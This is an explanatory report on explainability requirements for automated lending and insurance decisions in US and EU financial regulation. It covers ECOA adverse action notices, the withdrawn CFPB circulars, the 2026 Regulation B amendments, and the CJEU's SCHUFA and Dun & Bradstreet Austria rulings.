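# Explainability requirements in financial regulation across jurisdictions, and how they might be harmonised

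## What does it mean to explain an automated financial decision?

Banks, insurers and other financial firms use software to make, or help make, many decisions about their customers, such as whether to lend, what premium to charge and which card payments to block. Many countries impose explanation duties, which are legal or supervisory requirements to give reasons for, or information about, at least some of these decisions. A firm may owe the explanation to the customer, to its own managers, or to its supervisor (the public authority that oversees it). Legislators and supervisors wrote these duties at different times and for different purposes (to stop discrimination, to protect personal data, to keep banks solvent), so a single refused loan can fall under several of them.

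### From application to refusal

A lender begins with data about the applicant, such as income, existing debts and past repayments. A model fitted to the records of earlier borrowers converts the data into a score that represents how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender approves applicants who score above a cut-off, sometimes at an interest rate that depends on the score, and either refuses the others or has a member of staff review their applications.

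The traditional model is a points-based scorecard. An invented example gives 40 points for a steady job and 30 for low debt, deducts 50 for a missed payment in the past year, and has a cut-off of 60. An applicant with a steady job, low debt and one missed payment scores 20 and fails because of the missed payment, without which the score would have been 70. Anyone who has the scorecard and the application form can check this, and the deduction for a missed payment is the same for every applicant.

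Software works out from past cases how a machine-learning model should combine its inputs, and the effect of one input can depend on the values of many others. A missed payment might count heavily against an applicant with large debts but hardly at all against someone with twenty years of on-time payments. Some machine-learning models are still easy to follow. A small decision tree, for example, is a series of if-then questions that a clerk could work through by hand. A neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, is much harder to follow. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, points out that such a network can have more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) than there are data points, and that nobody can conclusively trace its output back to particular combinations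 of inputs. The paper also cites research on cognitive load suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at a time, so a bank could hand over a complete description of its model that no reader could use.

Lenders accept the difficulty of explaining complex models because these models usually predict better. Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues (2023) note in *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* that this is not always true, and Canada's banking supervisor, in a joint report with the Global Risk Institute, has also doubted that complexity necessarily improves accuracy. Where a simpler model predicts about as well, the lender could avoid the difficulty by using it.

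### Explainability and interpretability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish explainability from interpretability, though people often use the words interchangeably. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why the model recommended refusing an application. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, such as how it got from the application to a score. If people can interpret a model, they can also explain its outputs, as with the scorecard, but the converse does not hold. For example, a bank may be able to give some account of why a neural network scored an applicant low even if no one can meaningfully follow the network's arithmetic.

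Analysts apply post hoc methods to a finished model to describe its behaviour from outside. Feature-attribution methods divide a result among the inputs, so that an insurer can tell a driver that driving history accounted for 40% of the influence on the premium and vehicle type for 30%. Counterfactual methods search for the smallest change in the applicant's data that would have changed the decision. A lender can then tell an applicant that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Researchers dispute how faithfully either kind of method describes the model.

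An explanation can also cover one decision or the model's behaviour in general. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body through which national financial authorities coordinate, illustrates the difference with credit scoring. A global explanation gives the key drivers of scores across all relevant borrowers, while a local explanation gives those behind one borrower's score. Income may matter most across the whole loan book even when a particular applicant was refused because of a missed payment, so the global explanation alone would mislead her about why she was refused.

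Both properties come in degrees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable will often have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent", and that the threshold will depend on the context and on who is asking.

Transparency is different from explainability. The Financial Stability Board uses the word to mean the extent to which the relevant people receive appropriate information about a model. A firm can disclose everything it has and still be unable to explain a decision, because neither the developer nor the user understands how the model turns inputs into outputs. Conversely, some vendors understand their products well enough but withhold the details from the banks that license them. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used,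 which they attributed to third-party models.

### How official bodies define the term

Regulators have not agreed on one definition of explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collected all the definitions below except the last, which is the Financial Stability Board's own.

| Body | What someone should be able to understand | Who that someone is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five US financial agencies (2021) | "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs" | Not stated |
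| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor (2021) | The AI's decision processes and outcomes | Bank personnel |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | How the system arrived at an outcome | The people whom the outcome affects |
| International Association of Insurance Supervisors (2025) | How the system makes decisions or predictions | Not stated, but the insights must be understandable and relevant |
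| UK Prudential Regulation Authority, the supervisor of banks and insurers (2023) | The workings of the model | Not stated, but in non-technical terms |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute (2023) | How the system made a decision | Not stated |
| Financial Stability Board (2026) | How the system generates outputs from inputs, including the relative importance of the inputs | "Humans" |

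The five agencies wrote the first American definition for a questionnaire, the FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (RFI). The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, was one of the five. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis site, reproduces the definition, which applied only "for the purposes of this RFI". Its scope was still broad. *Shearman & Sterling Discusses Financial Regulators’ Request on How Firms Use AI* (2021), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the agencies worried about firms being unable to explain how their AI works overall or how it reaches individual outcomes. By 2024 the Financial Stability Board was citing the same wording in an international report.

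Most definitions in the table concern how a model works, which the Basel paper calls interpretability. NIST reverses the terms, using explainability for how a system made a decision and interpretability for why it did so and what the decision means to the user. An engineer trained on NIST's framework and a supervisor who has read the Basel paper will therefore use the two words in opposite senses. The Financial Stability Board adds a third sense of interpretability, the ease of predicting what a model will do. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023), an academic review of EU, US and UK documents, found no consensus on either word.

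In February 2026 the US Treasury published a lexicon of AI terms for the financial sector and a version of NIST's risk framework adapted to financial firms. In its announcement, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, it named inconsistent terminology as one of the things that had made governance and oversight harder.

For comparing laws, though, the right-hand column of the table probably matters more than the choice between "how" and "why". A technical specification of the neural network would largely satisfy the five agencies' wording, but it would not help meet the OECD's, which calls for easy-to-understand information for the person affected.

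### Three audiences for one refusal

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, asks "Explainable to whom?" in its report on explainable AI in finance. Suppose a bank's model has turned down an application for a credit card. The applicant wants to know why she was refused, whether the bank had her data right, and what would have to change for her to succeed. The bank's managers and its validators (staff who test models independently of the people who built them) want to know whether the model reached its decision on sensible grounds and would do so reliably for other applicants. The supervisor wants to know whether the bank understands and controls the model well enough to use it, and whether refusals of this kind comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law.

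Yeo and colleagues rank audiences by how much information they need. Customers need the least and care about the local explanation. Developers and regulators need global explanations, and regulators need everything, including whatever the customer gets. This ranking is plausible, but the audiences also need different kinds of information. Nannini and colleagues stress that explanations serve different purposes: the person subject to a decision may need one to contest it or obtain a better outcome, a developer to find faults, and an auditor to judge whether the model is ready for use. An applicant can't work out what to do next from a validation report full of average error rates, and a validator can't judge from a sentence about that applicant's missed payment whether the model treats missed payments sensibly across the loan book.

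Even the two expert audiences, supervisory authorities and banks, disagree about what counts as a sufficient explanation. Yeo and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the authorities considered every type of information on a list relevant, while banks considered only some types relevant. They add that this disagreement often delays approval of new services.

Some authorities adjust their demands to the audience. The insurance supervisors' association holds that auditors and supervisors need more comprehensive technical information than policyholders do. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, examined explainability in greater depth where a firm had to justify decisions to its employees or to outsiders such as clients or investors. But according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, most existing requirements don't distinguish between audiences. Proposals to judge explanations by their purpose are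 meant to fill this gap.

### Which rules bind

One common source of explanation duties is anti-discrimination law, which forbids lenders from treating applicants worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. Requiring lenders to give reasons makes hidden discrimination easier to detect. The main US duty to give refused applicants reasons comes from one such law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

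Data protection law also applies to lenders because they use personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful" information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions. It also gives them a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision (one made without meaningful human involvement) that has legal or similarly significant effects. Nannini and colleagues describe a long debate among scholars over whether these provisions create a right to an explanation or are too vague to do so.

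AI law attaches duties to the system itself. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) note in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* that credit and insurance underwriting are the finance-specific uses that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, which makes them subject to special duties.

Statutes and EU regulations of these three types are binding. A lender that breaks them can face fines, court orders or claims from customers.

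Supervisory guidance sets out what a supervisor expects of firms. Guidance on explainability usually deals with model risk management, which means a firm's controls against loss or harm from wrong or misused models. Guidance does not by itself create a legal duty, but a bank has reason to follow it because the authority that wrote it also inspects the bank and can enforce the laws behind it. The weight guidance carries in practice varies by country.

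Other documents, such as the Treasury's lexicon, have no supervisor's powers behind them. The law firm ZwillGen describes the lexicon as an optional tool that does not control legal interpretation, but expects people to cite it as evidence of what reasonable AI governance looks like. The Financial Stability Board offers its sound practices as a "menu" and says it does not intend to set an international standard; the Bank of Japan announced the final version in October 2026. Technical standards also fall into this group unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2026), the American edition of an international specification, matches explainability methods to the objectives of different groups, from industry to end users.

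Crisanto and colleagues found that financial authorities in only a few jurisdictions have written rules specifically for AI. In an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024, most respondents had no plans for new ones. They explain that existing financial rules already cover governance, risk management and consumer protection, and that supervisors prefer rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses. A bank must therefore often work out its explanation duties from texts that never mention explainability. Only a couple of the model risk guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed use the term. In the others, a reader has to infer a need for explainability from provisions on documentation, validation and the board's understanding of the model.

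## What must a United States lender tell an applicant it refuses?

A US lender that turns a consumer down must either give her its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which dates from the 1970s, and Regulation B, the rule that implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains Regulation B and an official commentary on it. If the lender relied on a file or score from a credit bureau (a company that collects people's repayment records), the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires further disclosures.

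### Who gets a notice, and when

Lenders must give notice after an "adverse action". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) lists the main cases as refusing an application, closing an account, worsening the terms of an existing account, and refusing to raise a credit limit.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, gives the lender 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision once it has all the information it normally considers. An enquiry can also count as an application. For example, a lender that tells a caller it would not approve her mortgage because of a past bankruptcy has refused an application. A lender that offers different terms from those the applicant wanted has made a counteroffer, and must send an adverse action notice within 90 days if she doesn't accept it.

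The lender must send a written notice that states what it did, who it is, that federal law forbids discrimination in lending, and which federal agency oversees its compliance. The notice must also either give the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant of their right to request them. If the lender chooses the second option, it has to give reasons only if the applicant asks within 60 days, and it then has 30 days to answer.

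The requirements are looser in some cases. A business with revenue above $1 million must ask in writing for the reasons, and the lender need only notify it of the refusal within a reasonable time. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give the notice and the reasons orally. When several people apply together, the lender need notify only one of them, normally the primary applicant.

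### What counts as a reason

The reasons must be "specific" and indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the adverse action. Under Regulation B, a lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Neither statement would tell the applicant in the earlier scorecard example, who scored 20 against a cut-off of 60, anything she couldn't have guessed from the refusal. A notice that named her missed payment would comply.

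*Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Collazo, 2021) quotes the legislative history on why lenders must explain refusals. Congress expected consumers to benefit from learning, for example, that a lender had refused them because they had only recently moved to the area or changed jobs. It also expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their refusals.

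The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even one that looks odd to the applicant, such as "age of automobile". If the lender combines a score with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if her score fell into a grey band and a member of staff then refused her. A lender that automatically refuses an applicant because of one fact, such as a bankruptcy, must name that fact.

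The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" and leave her to work out that hers was too short. This is much harder to do when the factor is unfamiliar and she can't guess whether her value was too high or too low. The notice therefore gives her less information than a counterfactual explanation would.

The regulation does not specify how many reasons a lender must give or how to choose them. The commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help, and it describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which she fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

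Suppose an applicant earned 20 points for income, 10 for debt and 25 for payment history, while applicants who only just passed averaged 25, 30 and 30. Her shortfalls are 5, 20 and 5, so the lender would list debt first. The other comparison group may have different averages and so produce a different list.

Both methods depend on a scorecard. A machine-learning model may have no separate points for debt until someone uses a post hoc method to assign them. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. A lender using a machine-learning model may find this similarity hard to demonstrate, because the model has no agreed factor scores from which to calculate the results for comparison.

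### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

The duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) apply when a lender bases an adverse action even partly on a credit bureau's report. The lender must disclose the numerical score it used and the key factors that lowered it (15 U.S.C. § 1681m). It must also name the bureau and explain that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. The notice must tell the applicant that she has 60 days to get a free copy of her report, and that she may dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it with the bureau.

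The statute defines key factors as all the elements that adversely affected the person's score, in order of their effect. The list is normally limited to four factors, but a fifth is allowed if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the person.

These factors explain the score, but Regulation B requires the lender to give its reasons for the decision. A lender might refuse someone because her income is too low for the loan, while the key factors behind her score are an old late payment and several recent card applications. She could fix everything on the FCRA list and still be refused. Under the commentary, a lender therefore does not satisfy ECOA by disclosing the key factors or by telling an applicant that it consulted her credit report. If it refused her because of overdue debts in that report, it must cite those debts.

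The FCRA imposes a lighter duty on lenders that use third-party data from outside the credit bureaus. If such data leads a lender to refuse consumer credit or charge more for it, the lender must tell the consumer that she may ask why. If she asks in writing within 60 days, the lender must disclose the "nature of the information". She is not entitled to a score, ranked factors or a free copy of the information. Some newer models use this kind of data, and the ECOA reasons matter more for the applicants they assess.

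The FCRA also covers some applicants whom the lender accepts. If a lender uses a credit report to set terms materially worse than those it gives a substantial proportion of its customers, it must generally send the customer a notice with her credit score and the key factors behind it, unless she got the specific terms she applied for. This notice, too, explains the score but not why the lender set a particular interest rate based on it.

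### The Apple Card inquiry

The limits of these duties became a public issue in November 2019, when a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns, and a customer service agent could not explain the difference. Goldman Sachs, the issuing bank, decided who got a card and on what terms. The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial supervisor, investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

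The department's examiners ran a regression analysis (a statistical comparison that holds other characteristics constant) on the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence that the bank had treated women differently on purpose, or that neutral criteria had produced an unlawful disparity. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

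The department also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. The bank could explain every decision, citing factors such as income, indebtedness and missed payments, even though complaints on Twitter had described a "black box". It had not given customers the same explanations, and the department criticised it for poor transparency and for making cardholders wait six months before they could appeal their terms.

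Much of that silence was lawful. The department said that federal law requires reasons for refusing credit, but not for the amount or terms of credit granted. That summary is slightly too narrow, because Regulation B also requires reasons when a lender closes an account or refuses a request for a higher limit. But a new customer who accepts a card and dislikes the limit is not entitled to a statement of principal reasons, however much higher her husband's limit is.

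The bank dropped the waiting period soon after the complaints. In June 2020 it and Apple introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to complete, such as paying down card debt, in order to be approved. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had obtained a card. No duty to explain refusals required the programme, but it probably served those applicants better than a list of four factors would have.

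### Two circulars on complex models

The CFPB has issued two circulars on how it interprets existing law as applied to machine learning. In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, it concluded that the notice requirement applies to all credit decisions, regardless of the technology used. Under this interpretation, a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and not understanding its own method is no defence.

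The CFPB still allowed lenders to use neural networks if they could produce accurate reasons for a refusal, but showing that the reasons are accurate is difficult. In a footnote, the CFPB wrote that post hoc methods only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. It set no test or error rate by which a lender could tell whether it had validated the approximation.

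Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons for refusal. In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023 and published in the Federal Register the following April, the CFPB (2024) explained that lenders may use these forms but may not simply tick the closest reason if the real one is not listed. They must then change the form or write the real reason under "other".

The agency gave two examples of the detail it expected. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would likely break the rule, even if the lender believes that profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would likely be too vague, and the lender would probably have to name the type of shop or goods. The agency cited a 2008 Federal Trade Commission complaint against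 CompuCredit, a card company that allegedly reduced limits for customers who used pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB gave a good argument for this level of detail. Lenders need not explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness, so the applicant learns only the factor's name, and she learns almost nothing if that name is vague. The CFPB added that an accurate notice does not make using the factor lawful, because a lender that discloses its use of shopping habits may still be discriminating.

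### What withdrawal changed

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Its running list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, gives that date for each, and both are among the 67 documents in its formal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

In the notice, the agency said it now issues guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduces the burden on firms. It also argued that it needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and that firms had no strong claim to rely on documents that were never binding. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" while it reviews each document.

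The National Consumer Law Center, which trains and supports lawyers who represent consumers, reads the notice as a pause that casts no doubt on any particular document (NCLC, 2025). That is nearly right. The agency claims in the notice that "many" of its past documents misread the statutes, but its two examples concern fees for account information and advances on wages, and it does not specifically criticise either circular.

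Statute, regulation and official commentary all remained in place, and most of what the circulars contained came from there in the first place.

| Point in the circulars | Where it stands after withdrawal |
| --- | --- |
| "You failed our score" is not a reason | Regulation B |
| Reasons must accurately describe the factors actually scored | Official commentary |
| An odd-looking factor must still appear if it was a principal reason | Official commentary |
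| Ticking the closest box on the sample form is not enough | Commentary on the sample forms |
| Not understanding one's own model is no defence | Withdrawn Circular 2022-03 only |
| Lenders must be able to validate post hoc explanations | Withdrawn Circular 2022-03 only |
| "Insufficient projected income" likely misdescribes a refusal over profession | Withdrawn Circular 2023-03 only |

The last three rows are interpretations, and a court could reach the same results without them. Regulation B contains no exception for models that are hard to understand, so a lender that argued for one would need another legal basis. NCLC points out that courts weigh the reasoning in such documents for themselves, and that lawyers can still use it whether or not the agency endorses it. It adds that a later director could restore the circulars as easily as the current one withdrew them.

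While its review lasts, the CFPB does not intend to prioritise action against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance, and it is reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. Bank supervisors, state attorneys general and private claimants still have their own powers. A lender that sends vague notices in 2026 is therefore breaking the same rule as in 2024 but has less reason to expect a federal investigation.

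### Regulation B after the 2026 amendments

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page, the main change was to remove the "effects test". Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that was neutral on its face but disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. The amended rule states that ECOA does not recognise this kind of liability, known as disparate-impact liability. The CFPB acted on this view before the rule took effect on 21 July. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, reports that the agency told Congress in the spring that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

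The amendments to Regulation B did not change the section on adverse action notices. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), which strongly criticizes the amendments, lists that section among the unchanged parts.

The amendments partly weaken one purpose of the notice. Suppose a model refuses many applicants because of their length of residence, and these refusals fall more heavily on one ethnic group. Before July 2026, a cluster of notices citing residence could have prompted an investigation into whether the lender had a good enough business reason for using that factor. Under the amended rule, such a pattern matters only if it helps to show intent to discriminate. The new commentary still forbids lenders from deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, and a notice that names a strange factor could be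 a first clue that a lender is doing so.

The loss is smaller than it may seem. One person's notice never proved a disparate impact, because that takes data on many applicants, such as the data New York's examiners had for the Apple Card. The notice's other uses, such as showing applicants what to improve and helping them catch a lender's mistakes, don't depend on discrimination law. A separate CFPB rule of 1 May 2026 may matter as much for detecting discrimination. It removed the reasons for refusals from the data the agency had planned to collect on small-business lending, so outsiders will find it harder to see patterns in those reasons.

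A court may yet restore the effects test. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026, arguing that ECOA itself permits disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written argument runs until 12 January 2027. It predicts an appeal whoever wins, and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. NCLC argues that the text does support them, and cites fifty years of consistent interpretation.

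### State enforcement and state AI laws

Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under laws other than ECOA. The federal Fair Housing Act allows them for mortgages, and some states' credit discrimination laws may allow them for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes. New York's Department of Financial Services has written to remind lenders that practices with a disparate impact may still break state law.

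In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The allegations included unfair outcomes from its AI underwriting model and inaccurate reasons in its refusal notices. Because the case settled, no court ruled on how accurate a model-generated reason has to be.

Other states have legislated on automated decisions in general. As passed in 2024, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 went well beyond ECOA. It required a firm that used AI in an adverse decision to state the principal reasons and how much the AI contributed, let the consumer correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. Banks and credit unions counted as compliant if their supervisors examined them under rules at least as strict. Lawmakers later postponed the start from February to June 2026 and kept debating revisions, so the 2024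 text may not reflect a Colorado lender's current duties.

California's privacy agency completed rules on automated decision-making in 2025, and firms must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover lending. They require a firm to notify people before using an automated decision-making system, give them access to information about its logic and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The rules will probably affect lenders less than these requirements suggest, because the state privacy statute behind them exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That information includes much of what a bank knows about its borrowers.

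Opponents in Washington have tried to stop such laws. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so lenders must still comply with the statute unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

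## What must a lender in the European Union explain to a customer?

In the European Union (EU), a lender's duty to explain a decision depends mainly on how it used software to reach that decision, whereas in the United States the refusal itself triggers the duty to give reasons. EU customers usually have to ask for the explanation, and three laws give them a right to one. The GDPR covers decisions that software makes alone, the Consumer Credit Directive covers loan assessments in which software played any part, and the AI Act covers decisions that rest on the output of a high-risk AI system.

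### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the credit bureau involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law is final, treated the article as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

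A firm may automate the decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The explanation duty itself is in Articles 13 to 15. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data) to tell people in advance that it makes such decisions, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and likely consequences for them. Article 15 entitles a person to the same information on request. It matters most to an applicant who has been refused, because her request can concern her own case. The advance notice can only be general, since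 it comes before anyone has scored her.

None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Only the preamble does, and a preamble guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself. This gap made the scholars' long debate possible.

The word "solely" also seemed to give lenders an easy way to avoid both the prohibition and the information duty. A bank could have an employee sign off each refusal and then argue that a human had made the decision. The SCHUFA case tested a version of this argument.

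### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells businesses information about consumers' creditworthiness. It calculates a person's score by assigning them to a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of the data, which she considered wrong.

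SCHUFA told the loan applicant her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, an academic case note, reports that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan.

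OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

In December 2023 the CJEU held that a credit bureau can itself take a decision under Article 22 by producing a score, if that score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants a loan. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The court considered the effect significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a loan in almost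 all cases where the score was too low.

The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could not demand an explanation from the bureau, because it would have made no decision. She might demand one from the bank, but the bank generally does not know how the bureau arrived at the score. Each firm could send her to the other. This seems the stronger of the court's two arguments, since this had already happened to OQ.

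Under the ruling, whether a credit bureau's score counts as a decision depends on what the lender does with it, which the bureau can't tell from its own calculations. The same score could be a decision at a bank that follows it almost automatically but only information at one that weighs it against payslips and an interview. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* makes a similar point and lists the questions the CJEU left to the German court: whether the score had in fact determined the refusal, whether an exception to the prohibition applied, and whether SCHUFA met the GDPR's other requirements.

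The exceptions mattered to the industry because, without one, the scoring is unlawful however well the bureau explains it. Germany has a statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it qualified, since it regulates only the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU added that a national law authorising automated decisions must also respect the GDPR's general principles.

Data protection authorities have since applied the ruling to other firms. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the Austrian authority accepted that an energy supplier could rely on the contract exception, on the evidence in that case. The same article describes a firm that rejected applications without human involvement and then sent boilerplate to people who asked for the logic behind the decisions. The authority found that this did not give them the intelligible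 information the GDPR requires.

The SCHUFA ruling helps an applicant only if the score was decisive. If the bank's employee actually weighs the score with other evidence, neither the bureau nor the bank has made a solely automated decision, so the duty to explain the logic does not apply.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

SCHUFA established who owes the information when both a credit bureau and a lender are involved, but not what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means. That question came before the CJEU in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

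An Austrian operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a woman known as CK because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had used an automated process to rate her as insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic to her. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court claiming that trade secrecy relieved it of any duty to say more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this explanation was not enough for her to understand how her score was produced.

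The ruling was final, but the company disclosed nothing more. Vienna's city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act because they thought the company had already complied. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court then had to decide exactly what the company must disclose, and it appointed an expert to advise it.

The expert's list included the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value that CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers. The court had reason to want a check, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment sent to the operator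 had led it to refuse her a €10 contract.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data the system used and how. The controller must do this even if the system is complicated.

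The CJEU reached this reading partly by comparing translations. The word for "meaningful" suggests useful or relevant information in some languages and important information in others, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The court decided that the information must be all of these. It gave more weight to the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, as Article 22 allows. People cannot contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it, so the court was already judging explanations by what they enable the recipient to do.

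This purpose also explains why the court did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible, so a company can't meet its duty by handing over the algorithm. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation that tells CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.

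The two parts of the judgment are not entirely consistent, because a statement of what would have changed the result need not reveal much about the procedure that produced it. A company could give CK a correct counterfactual without telling her about most of the factors in her score. The Court of Justice suggested only that a national court *could* find such information sufficient, so companies would be unwise to assume that it always will be. The explanation must also describe the procedure "actually applied", so a plausible account that does not match the model would fail. Some critics doubt that technical explanations can meet this standard in a way that helps customers.

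The CJEU was more specific about the contradiction between the good score and the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent the operator a different profile from the one it showed CK, she was entitled to see that profile as part of her personal data. The company also had to explain how it had arrived at that result.

The CJEU also held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The person should still receive some information. An Austrian statute normally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because the interests must be weighed case by case.

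SCHUFA's reply to OQ, that trade secrecy prevented it from naming the factors, would therefore no longer be enough, because the company cannot decide for itself whether its secrecy claim is valid. Enforcing the right can still take a long time. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then went back to Vienna.

### Loan assessments that involve automated processing

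The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, sets a much lower threshold for requiring an explanation than the GDPR. Under Article 18, a consumer has a right to an explanation whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This right applies even if an employee made the final decision, regardless of how much weight the employee gave to the score. The simple points-based scorecard would also qualify if a computer added up the points.

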